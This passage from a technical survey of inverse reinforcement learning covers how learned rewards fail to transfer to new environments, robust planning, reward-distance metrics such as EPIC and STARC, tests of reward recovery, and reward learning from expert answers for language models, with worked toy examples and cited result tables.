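A reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can cause the same failure. For example, a reward of 100 for every press in Left fits the expert who starts in Right and always presses button 1, as long as going to Left carries a penalty of 100. If the agent starts in Left in the new house, it collects the 100 without the penalty and never leaves.

*CLARE* (2023) calls this problem reward extrapolation error and addresses it by supplementing the expert's demonstrations with plentiful, lower-quality data from other behaviour, so that fewer places are unfamiliar. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) notes that existing methods often overestimate the rewards of unseen actions. It uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. This caution makes exploration less likely, but it doesn't reveal what the expert would have wanted in unfamiliar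 places.

### Planning with the average reward

If several rewards fit the demonstrations, the agent could choose the policy with the smallest average loss across them. The loss of a policy π under a reward r is the best return possible under r minus the return of π under r. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is linear in r because a return is a weighted sum of rewards. So the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, and the agent only has to plan once.

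Averaging the room reward and the button reward gives the halfway reward, which is 0.5 for being in Right and 0.25 for pressing button 1. After the electrician swaps the wires, the log-odds of pressing button 1 are 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so a soft-optimal agent presses each button half the time and spends 50 per cent of its time in Right. It would spend 62.2 per cent of its time there with the room reward and 37.8 per cent with the button reward.

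This compromise depends on which candidates the learner includes. A reward of 3 per step in Right and −1 per press of button 1 fits the demonstrations equally well. Adding it to the average raises the time in Right to 69.7 per cent. If the learner instead adds the reward of −1 per step in Right and 1 per press, the time falls to 37.8 per cent.

Scale matters too when the expert is a perfect maximiser, because its behaviour does not determine the size of each reward. Suppose the learner averages a reward of 1 per step in Right with some reward for pressing button 1, and the agent maximises this average in the rewired house. The agent always presses button 1 if the second reward is more than 0.5 per press, and always presses button 2 if it is less.

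The feasible reward set is unbounded, so the average of every reward that fits is undefined without further choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for a bounded subset that favours no particular behaviour and plan with its centroid, the average of the rewards in it.

The usual choice, which dates back to 2007 work by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, is to give equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others. One of their examples is an environment with two states and four deterministic policies. When the discount factor is close to 1 and the reward is drawn at random from this range, one of the four policies has a 1/6 probability of being optimal. It would be 1/4 if all four were equally likely to be optimal.

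They therefore limit the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. For a soft-optimal expert, the rewards that fit are τ log π(a|s) plus potential shaping by any function V. If each V(s) is equally likely to be anywhere between −C and C, the shaping averages to zero, and the centroid is

r̄(s, a) = τ log π(a|s).

The centroid is easy to estimate because its formula requires the expert's policy but not the dynamics. However, it only restates the expert's behaviour. In the two-room house it equals the button reward apart from a constant, so an agent maximising it always presses button 1 after the rewiring and never reaches Right from Left. The centroid weights the whole set equally, and here it does worse than the average of two hand-picked candidates.

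Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already found that the centroid reward can fail in new environments. They argue that it minimises the average error when the learner knows nothing else. But treating every policy as equally likely gives no extra weight to simple goals, such as reaching a room, which are the usual reason for expecting a reward to transfer. The centroid is safe in the original environment because it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so its best policy is also best under the true reward.

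For a deterministic, optimal expert, the centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to the other actions. In unvisited states, the algorithm assigns 1/A to every action, where A is the number of actions. With five actions that is 0.2, so the agent has an incentive to return to states the expert visited and repeat the expert's actions there.

Lazzati and Metelli's experiments show this tendency clearly. They used a 10 × 10 grid with four arrow actions and one for staying in place. In the new environment the arrows were reversed, and in some runs certain cells were off limits. They compared the agent's policy with a "mimic", the policy whose frequencies of states and actions in the new grid come closest to the expert's in the old one. The two policies were similar, and both tried to repeat the expert's actions. When the agent started outside the states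 the expert had visited, the mimic headed for the ones the expert had visited most, while an agent using the centroid for a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert went to any of them. When an agent planned with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, its behavior looked unrelated to the expert's.

These comparisons are visual, and there is no true reward to score the policies against. They suggest that the centroid extends the expert's habits in a more orderly way than an arbitrarily chosen reward does. But if the expert pressed the arrows to reach a destination, an agent that presses the same arrows after they have been reversed would still serve the expert badly.

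### Limiting the worst case

An average also hides how far apart the candidates are. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the output whose largest possible error is smallest. If R is the set of rewards that fit, the objective for planning in a new environment is

minimise over π: max over r in R of [best return under r − return of π under r].

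If the true reward is in R, the agent's loss cannot exceed this minimum, which the learner can in principle calculate before the agent acts. If the minimum is too high, the learner needs more information from the expert. The guarantee fails if the learner has the wrong model of the expert and has excluded the true reward from R.

Suppose R contains only the room reward and the button reward, and the agent starts in Left in the rewired house. Always pressing button 1 loses 1 if the room reward is true, and always pressing button 2 loses 1 if the button reward is true. Pressing each button half the time loses 0.5 whichever reward is true, and no policy has a lower worst-case loss.

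The answer also depends on the range of candidates. If R also contains the rewards of 3 and −1 per step in Right, with the matching rewards of −1 and 1 per press, the best policy presses button 2 in 62.5 per cent of steps and can lose up to 1.875. With no limit on the candidates, the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy in this house, so the objective ranks them all equally. The demonstrations don't supply a limit, so the learner has to set one.

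Minimising the worst-case loss also doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a new door leads to a cellar whose reward could be anything from −10 to 10 per step, while Right gives 1. An agent that maximises its worst possible return stays in Right. An agent that minimises its worst possible loss spends 45 per cent of its time in the cellar, because compared with the best choice it could lose 9 per step by always staying in Right and 11 by always staying in the cellar.

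*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tests the more cautious kind of planning in a simulated world called Lavaland. Alice, a designer, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training environment has no lava, so her reward may not score lava sensibly, but the test environment contains it. The robot treats what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, considers the other rewards she might have meant, and plans to avoid bad outcomes under any of them. It avoids the lava even when it has no ready-made lava feature and must work from raw observations.

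Worst-case planning has a weakness in that adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which candidate looks worst, even though it does not change which behaviour that candidate favours. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) offers a version that compares each policy with the expert's demonstrations under the same candidate, so the constant cancels. The method balances the average return against the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, so a user can choose how much weight to give the worst cases. It needs a probability for each candidate reward, which purely worst-case planning does not. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

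Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case loss is computationally hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, across the rewards in R. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2.

One example uses a simulated three-lane road dotted with balls, squares and triangles, which Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner sees one demonstration and five comparisons consistent with these values, and must estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The rewards that fit this evidence allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A learner that picked an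 arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range matters more than the midpoint here because it includes zero, which means the six pieces of evidence do not establish which policy Alice prefers. A method that returned a single reward would not have shown this uncertainty.

### Estimating the reward and the new values together

Even after the learner has settled on one reward in principle, it has to estimate that reward from limited data. Hao and colleagues study how the estimation error carries over when an agent plans in a new environment. They call the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations the source and the new one the target. The learner also has recorded transitions from the target, which need not come from an expert.

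In the obvious two-stage method, the learner estimates the reward from the source data, then treats this estimate as the true reward and solves the soft Bellman equation for the target. The first stage requires solving a Bellman equation for the source, which a neural network usually does only approximately. The remaining discrepancy, called the residual, distorts the estimated reward and therefore the target values.

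A one-number version shows how joint estimation removes this distortion. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.5q, whose solution is 2, but training stops at 1.8. The right-hand side is then 1.9, which leaves a residual of 0.1. A two-stage learner passes 1.8 on to the target. Dividing the residual by 1 − 0.5 gives 0.2, exactly the missing amount. The same correction works wherever training stops, since

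q̂ + (1 + 0.5q̂ − q̂)/0.5 = 2 for every q̂.

Hao and colleagues prove that solving the source and target equations as one problem makes this correction automatically. Near the solution, the target equation gains a term that subtracts the reward error caused by the source residual. A small residual δ then shifts the target values only by an amount of order δ², rather than in proportion to δ.

The correction can't fix errors in the source equation. If the source data misrepresent the dynamics, for example by giving 0.5 where the correct value is 0.6, the error carries over into both methods. Joint estimation also has to solve a larger problem, and Hao and colleagues don't claim that it performs better with every finite dataset.

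It also requires both the source and target data to include the states and actions that the best target policy would use. The source data must also cover the behaviour of the anchor, the policy whose reward the analyst fixes in advance. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a room the expert never entered. Villin and colleagues don't need this coverage, but the bias in their bound for unlisted environments grows with the square of the largest reward weights the learner allows.

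Hao and colleagues compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They altered the clinical dynamics to create the target environment. The learner had 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each, and between 2,500 and 12,500 source episodes. The table gives average results for 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05. The last column shows results for a variant that starts from the two-stage solution and learns a joint correction to it.

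| Measure (lower is better) | Two-stage | Joint | Joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in target state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in target action values | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |
| Regret of the target policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Joint estimation reduced the error in the state values by 92 per cent but reduced the regret by less than 2 per cent. The two-stage learner badly misjudged how well its treatments would work, yet chose nearly the same treatments as the joint learner. An error shared by all the actions in a state doesn't change which of them looks best. The more accurate values are still useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the policy at all, since that decision depends on the predicted value. The pattern was the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.4, and the advantage of joint estimation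 was greatest when source data were scarce.

The joint correction predicted the target values about as well as full joint estimation, although its reward was much less accurate. Hao and colleagues attribute the reward's inaccuracy to the anchor, the option of giving no treatment. The method calculates every other reward relative to that option, so an error there affects all of them.

With unlimited data, the two-stage and joint methods reach the same answer, so joint estimation can't make up for a badly chosen anchor.

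## Testing whether the expert's reward was recovered

Suppose the two-room expert receives 1 for each step in Right, but a learner has inferred the button reward, which is 0.5 for each press of button 1. Only some common tests can expose this mistake.

| Test | Does it require the true reward? | Does the button reward pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new presses in the original house | No | Yes |
| Train a new agent in the original house | No, if people can judge its behaviour | Yes |
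| Rank long trajectories that start in the same room of the original house | No, if people know their quality | Yes |
| Refit the reward on resampled demonstrations | No | Yes |
| Train a new agent in the rewired house | No, if people can judge its behaviour | No |
| Predict new presses in the rewired house | No | No |
| Measure the distance to the true reward, using both wirings | Yes | No |

### High scores in the original environment

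Researchers often judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and examining what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. An agent that maximises the button reward always presses button 1. In the original house, this takes it to Right and keeps it there, which earns the highest possible return under the expert's true reward, so testing the policy there doesn't reveal that the learned reward is wrong.

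The likelihood of held-out demonstrations, meaning the probability that the fitted model gives them, can't reveal the mistake either. The two rewards predict the same behaviour in the original house, so any record from there is equally probable under both, however many presses it contains. A behavioural clone, which has no reward, can reach the same likelihood. Arora and Doshi list another measure, the share of demonstrated actions that the learned policy reproduces, and it has the same limitation.

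Gleave and colleagues give an example of how such a reward can fail. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until A becomes unreachable. Then it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. The rollout method can also reject a correct reward if the RL algorithm fails to optimise it.

### Comparing the learned reward with the true one

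In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the recovered reward with it directly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the squared difference between the two is a poor measure. Multiplying a reward by 100 produces a large squared difference without changing how the reward ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have a small squared difference but rank policies in opposite orders.

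Correlation is unaffected by scale and added constants, but it can still be low for equivalent rewards. A reward of 1 for each step in Right and a reward of 0.5 for each arrival in Right lead to the same behaviour in every house, because they differ only by potential shaping. But their correlation is zero if every combination of current room and next room is equally common.

Correlation can also be high when the two rewards favor opposite choices. Suppose the expert receives an extra 10 whenever the sun is shining, which is half the time. The learner infers this correctly but assigns the reward of 1 to being in Left, when the expert receives it for being in Right. The correlation is 0.98, because most of the variation comes from the weather, which the expert can't influence. An agent that maximizes the learned reward would always go to the wrong room.

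Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes potential shaping before it measures correlation. The first step replaces a reward r with

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

where E averages over states S and S′ and an action A, all chosen independently. If shaping lowers the reward for every step that begins in s, it lowers the first term and the average r(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. The term that begins in s′ cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes any added constant. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into the distance

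√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

If the average weights both rooms and both buttons equally, the room reward in the two-room house becomes 0.25 when the next room is Right and −0.25 when it is Left. The reward for arriving in Right becomes the same, so the distance between these two equivalent rewards is correctly 0. The button reward becomes 0.25 for button 1 and −0.25 for button 2. Its distance from the room reward depends on which transitions the experimenter uses to compare them. In the original house, button 1 always leads to Right, so the adjusted rewards agree everywhere and the distance is 0. With transitions from the rewired house the distance is 1, and with an equal mixture from both houses it is 0.71.

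Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with the learned reward is at most 16K‖r‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy makes a transition more common than it is in the comparison set. In the two-room house, the bound is 181D if all eight combinations of room, button and next room are equally common in that set. An agent that starts in Left can't lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.0055.

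The distance was more useful in practice than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards in the kind of maze Fu and colleagues had used, then trained new agents on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives average returns under the true reward; higher is better. "Mirage", which they built to fool the test, equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

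| Reward | EPIC distance, random agent's transitions | EPIC distance, random and expert transitions mixed | Policy trained with the reward | New agent, original maze | New agent, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
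| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Distances measured in the original maze predicted which rewards would work in the altered one. The table doesn't fairly compare the learning methods, because AIRL had only demonstrations while the two successful methods had direct information about the reward. The state-only result contrasts with Fu and colleagues' success in a similar maze. Mirage looked nearly perfect on a random agent's transitions, which rarely included the remote spot. A mixture of random and expert behaviour reached that spot often enough to reveal the problem.

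EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, which lets it cover transitions that might become possible later. But as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, this also means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. EPIC also doesn't separate the parts of a reward that the agent can influence from those it can't. In the weather example, the EPIC distance is only 0.10, although the two rewards favour opposite rooms.

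STARC distances, the kind that Skalse and Abate used to measure the effects of misspecification, use the dynamics to fix this. One version replaces each reward with

E[r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

where V is the value, under that reward, of a fixed policy such as pressing buttons at random. The result is how much better an action is than that policy's average action. It then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. The weather drops out at the first step, because no button affects it. In the original house the true reward then favours button 1 by exactly as much as the learned one favours button 2, and the distance is the largest possible.

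Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst possible loss, as a share of the range of returns, lies between two fixed multiples of a STARC distance. This guarantee applies to one environment at a time. The distance between the room and button rewards is zero under the original wiring but reaches its maximum when the wiring is reversed, so the experimenter has to compute it using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act.

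In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, this distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The distance is harder to estimate when states are continuous. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance was 0. Their estimate for the negative of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates put all the rewards in the expected order, but a single estimate would have been hard to interpret.

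### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

When nobody knows the true reward, researchers can test the learned one by freezing it and training a new agent on it from scratch. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards from a GAIL-style method often fail this test, even in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. They gave the learner 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated walking robots. A new four-legged "ant" trained on the final reward earned a negative return, and the other robots stopped improving well short of the expert's performance.

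The cause is probably that GAIL and AIRL update the policy in small steps to save computation. By the end of training, the reward only has to guide a policy that is already close to the expert's, so it may no longer give sensible scores to the clumsy behaviour a new agent starts with. AIRL shows the same pattern in the maze table, where it learned good policies but its rewards couldn't train new ones.

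Sapora and colleagues improved retraining in three ways. They trained the discriminator on the trajectories of all past policies, averaged five discriminators, each trained with its own policy, and occasionally restarted the policies from scratch. They also used an evolutionary search to find potential shaping that made the reward faster to learn from. The search needs a simulator that takes little compute, because it trains 64 agents in each of 300 generations.

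McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that agent, but new agents trained on the learned reward did worse. The researchers suggest that the comparisons then came mostly from good trajectories, which left the reward unreliable for agents that had just started training. Expert demonstrations may leave a similar gap, because they contain few examples of bad behaviour.

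A smaller experiment shows how this happens. An agent could earn reward only on one side of a wall with a doorway, and the original agents mostly stayed on that side. The reward network had little data about the other side and sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some new agents pursued these mistaken rewards and earned almost no actual reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the mistaken rewards shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

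Retraining in the original environment shows that a reward can produce the right behaviour without the policy it was learned with. The button reward passes this test too. Showing that it is wrong requires an environment where it and the room reward favour different actions, and not every change to the environment achieves this. In one of their transfer tests, Sapora and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the robot's actions with random ones. The same change in the two-room house would leave button 1 the best choice under both rewards. Their other test was more demanding and used ten variants of each robot with different limb lengths. Their full method beat behavioural cloning in both tests. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, also tested transfer by changing the dynamics in four simulated tasks, and Villin and colleagues measured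 the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments.

Outside a simulation, someone has to judge whether the agent trained on the recovered reward behaved well. This is easy if the task is to reach a door, but hard if the expert was balancing several aims. A bad result is also ambiguous, because the problem may be the RL algorithm rather than the reward.

### Predicting choices in a held-out environment

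Asking the expert to act in the new environment avoids both difficulties. The learner fits its reward without using these new demonstrations, computes what a soft-optimal expert would do there under that reward, and compares the prediction with what the expert actually did.

In the rewired house, an expert who prefers Right presses button 1 in 37.8 per cent of steps, while one who likes the button still presses it in 62.2 per cent. A simple test is to watch 51 presses and treat a majority for button 2 as evidence for the room reward and a majority for button 1 as evidence for the button reward. Whichever reward is true, the majority points to the wrong one about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for 17 presses. The likelihood, which was useless in the original house, also works here. If the expert prefers Right, 51 presses are typically several hundred times as probable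 under the room reward as under the button reward.

These error rates apply only to a choice between two specific rewards. If the expert's true reward were the average of the two, chance would determine the majority. The rates also hold only if the expert has noticed the new wiring.

### Ranking trajectories and refitting the reward

If the expert can't demonstrate anywhere else, the learner may still have trajectories of known quality from other people or agents. A correct reward should give the good ones higher totals than the bad ones. Failing this test is informative, but passing may not be. In the original house, for example, the room and button rewards give the same ranking of all unending trajectories that start in Left. The result also depends on how bad the bad trajectories are, as GRACE's perfect accuracy did. Trajectories from the rewired house, or short pieces that start in different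 rooms, would be more useful.

Another check is to create many new datasets, each as large as the original, by drawing trajectories at random from the demonstrations with repeats allowed, and then refit the reward to each one. If the fitted rewards differ greatly, the data don't determine the reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggest using their distance to group rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct, since several methods have arrived at a similar result.

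Agreement can also arise because the algorithms share a bias. When the feature-matching loop described earlier starts with both weights at zero, it always ends with twice as much weight on button 1 as on Right. With 1,700 presses, the refitted weight on Right would average 0.2 with a standard error of only 0.02, even though the true weight is 1. Starting each refit from different random weights would reveal the problem, because the results would spread out along the line of rewards that fit.

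### Flat rewards and episodes that end early

A reward that fails on retraining may have become constant, as GAIL's does once the learner matches the expert. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains why an agent can't learn from a constant reward. RL raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed, and if all the rewards are equal, these adjustments cancel on average. A discriminator that recognises every one of the learner's steps as fake is just as uninformative, because its output is close to zero everywhere. To detect either problem, a researcher can use the frozen reward to score trajectories from the expert, a half-trained agent and a random agent, and check whether the scores differ.

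The cancellation assumes that every episode lasts equally long. If the agent can affect when an episode ends, even a constant reward can produce impressive behaviour. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. They used a common GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), but fixed the untrained discriminator's output D at 0.5, so every step gave a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. The agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. It used no demonstrations and had learned only that falling over ends the reward.

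The same reward does harm when the expert wants to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert walks from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the episode ends, but an agent can also walk back from the second state to the first. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. If that reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.99, while walking back and forth between the first two states forever earns about 50. Kostrikov and colleagues saw a similar failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. With the positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the arm never learned to imitate the demonstrators.

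Another common reward, log D, is always negative, which creates the opposite bias, toward ending the episode early. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's steps from the expert's, so its agents may also learn to stop early. Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by learning a reward for the state after the end of an episode, which most implementations implicitly set to zero. A constant reward is also a useful control. If an agent trained on +1 or −1 per step does as well as one trained on the learned reward, the result is no evidence that the learner inferred anything from the expert.

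### The tests in a 2026 paper

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an example of current practice. Its method first trains a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. This network can be used to calculate how an action's log-probability changes with small changes to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, that gives the slope of Q with respect to the action, from which the method reconstructs Q, then V and finally the reward. Because the method doesn't alternate between fitting a reward and training a policy, it is two to three times as fast as the fastest competitor in most tasks.

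Chen and colleagues prove that the slopes leave one unknown number per state. Demonstrations in a single environment always leave this same gap. Chen and colleagues fill it mainly by preferring values that keep the implied rewards small, and they set the value of states after the end of an episode to zero. In the two-room house, choosing the reward with the smallest average square gives 0.2 per step in Right and 0.4 per press of button 1, apart from a constant. An agent that maximised this reward would go to the wrong room after the rewiring.

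Chen and colleagues used three kinds of test. For three mazes and a simulated kitchen, they trained a new agent on the frozen reward in the original environment, and the agent matched or outperformed the competing methods in most cases. For two object-handling tasks, they checked whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones. They also measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the same states and actions. This correlation averaged 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the best competing method, and the rank correlation averaged 0.85.

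The retraining results are better evidence than the score of a policy trained alongside the reward, but they establish only matching, the least demanding of the three meanings of recovery. The correlations concern the reward itself, but they were computed without first removing potential shaping, so they don't show how an agent would behave under other dynamics. Chen and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "stable and transferable reward signals", but no agent in these experiments had to act in a changed environment. Since they had the true rewards, they could have computed EPIC or STARC distances for the same networks, or moved a wall in one of the mazes and retrained the agents.

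## Learning rewards for language models from expert answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train it on expert answers by supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that raises the probability of each recorded token. To infer a reward from the same answers, a learner has to treat writing as a decision process. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) take the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Choosing a token only appends it to the text, so if the state is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". The dynamics are therefore known and deterministic, and the learner has to infer only the reward.

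Appending a token has the same effect whichever model does it, so the effects of actions can't change here as they did with the electrician's visit. Transfer therefore means using the learned reward on new prompts, or to train or guide a different model. According to *rePIRL* (2026), an explicit reward is useful in practice because developers can combine it with a second one, for example to shorten a model's reasoning without making it worse.

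*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the stronger claim that modelling the expert's reward lets a model make goal-directed decisions "even in unseen states". This depends on the learned reward being correct in those states. With deterministic dynamics and an unrestricted reward, fitting a reward is equivalent to cloning, so any advantage over cloning must come from restricting the reward or from training the model on text it generated.

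Making the reward depend only on the state, as AIRL does, doesn't limit the rewards that can be expressed for a language model. Each token leads to a different text, so a reward for the text reached can express any reward for the token chosen. Potential shaping also remains possible, so the reward is still ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the proof of this ambiguity to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. For text with no discounting, the ambiguity means that demonstrations can determine the total reward of a complete answer, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how to divide that total among the tokens.

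### The reward of a whole answer

The total has a simple formula. Let x be a prompt, y a complete answer and π_ref a reference model, usually the model before training. Suppose the expert chooses its answer probabilities π to maximise

(average of r(x, y) under π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This is the soft-optimal expert with a penalty for departing from the reference model in place of the entropy bonus.

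Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give a short proof of what such an expert does. Define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

τ log Z(x) − τ × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The expert has no influence over the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*. So π\* is the expert's policy. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the expert's probabilities π_E:

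r(x, y) = τ log(π_E(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x).

Any constant c(x) produces the same behaviour. If the expert fits this model and the learner knows τ and both sets of probabilities, the learner can determine the reward of a whole answer except for c(x).

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly half the time, the expert does so 90 per cent of the time, and τ is 1. The formula then gives a correct answer log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 more reward than a wrong one. Training another model with this reward, and with the same penalty for moving away from its starting point, multiplies its odds of being right by nine. A model that started at 80 per cent would reach 97 per cent, exceeding the expert's 90 per cent, which cloning could not achieve.

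### Experts, sample sizes and style

A real expert may not have chosen answers this way. A person who writes solutions to maths problems has never seen the reference model, so the analyst has to choose the reference and the temperature, and both choices affect the reward. Under the formula, any mistake that the expert makes more often than the reference model also counts as something the expert wanted.

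The demonstrations also don't include the expert's probabilities. They usually contain one answer per prompt, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token answers. With no restriction on the reward, the best fit gives the recorded answer an unlimited advantage over every other answer. The learner can only avoid this by generalising across prompts, and how it generalises depends on the network and its earlier training.

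The learned reward can also favour the expert's style over correctness. Suppose the expert in the example uses a particular layout 99 per cent of the time, whether right or wrong, and the reference model uses it half the time. The layout then adds log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 to an answer's reward, more than twice what being correct adds. A wrong answer in the expert's layout therefore scores higher than a right answer in another, even though the expert may not care about the layout. If the reference model had already used the layout 99 per cent of the time, the expert would have appeared indifferent to it.

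One remedy is to restrict the reward to a short list of features. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use features of the whole response and train a small classifier on them to separate expert responses from the model's own. The resulting reward is readable and improved models with and without earlier fine-tuning. But it can only reflect the aspects of style and substance that whoever writes the list chooses to include.

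### R-AIRL

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) try to remove the influence of style by choosing the examples carefully. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from experts' written reasoning as well as their final answers. It trains a critic, a network that classifies text as good or bad reasoning.

The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any of the model's attempts that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the model's other attempts and corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning. For arithmetic, the researchers corrupt a solution by flipping a plus or minus sign, altering a number slightly or swapping the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical and general questions, they ask ChatGPT to write plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. Both sets contain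 text in the expert's style and in the model's, so style alone can't separate them.

R-AIRL's critic gives a probability D that a token belongs to good reasoning, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D), averaged over the answer. AIRL uses the same expression, but R-AIRL's D is an ordinary classifier without AIRL's special form, so the argument that AIRL recovers the expert's reward does not apply to R-AIRL. An ideal critic would measure how much more common a piece of text is among the good examples than among the bad ones, so the reward would depend on the bad examples the researchers made.

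They tested the method on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly when the critic scored only the last token. The last column gives the results of training with a checker that has access to the right answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Checker |
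|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

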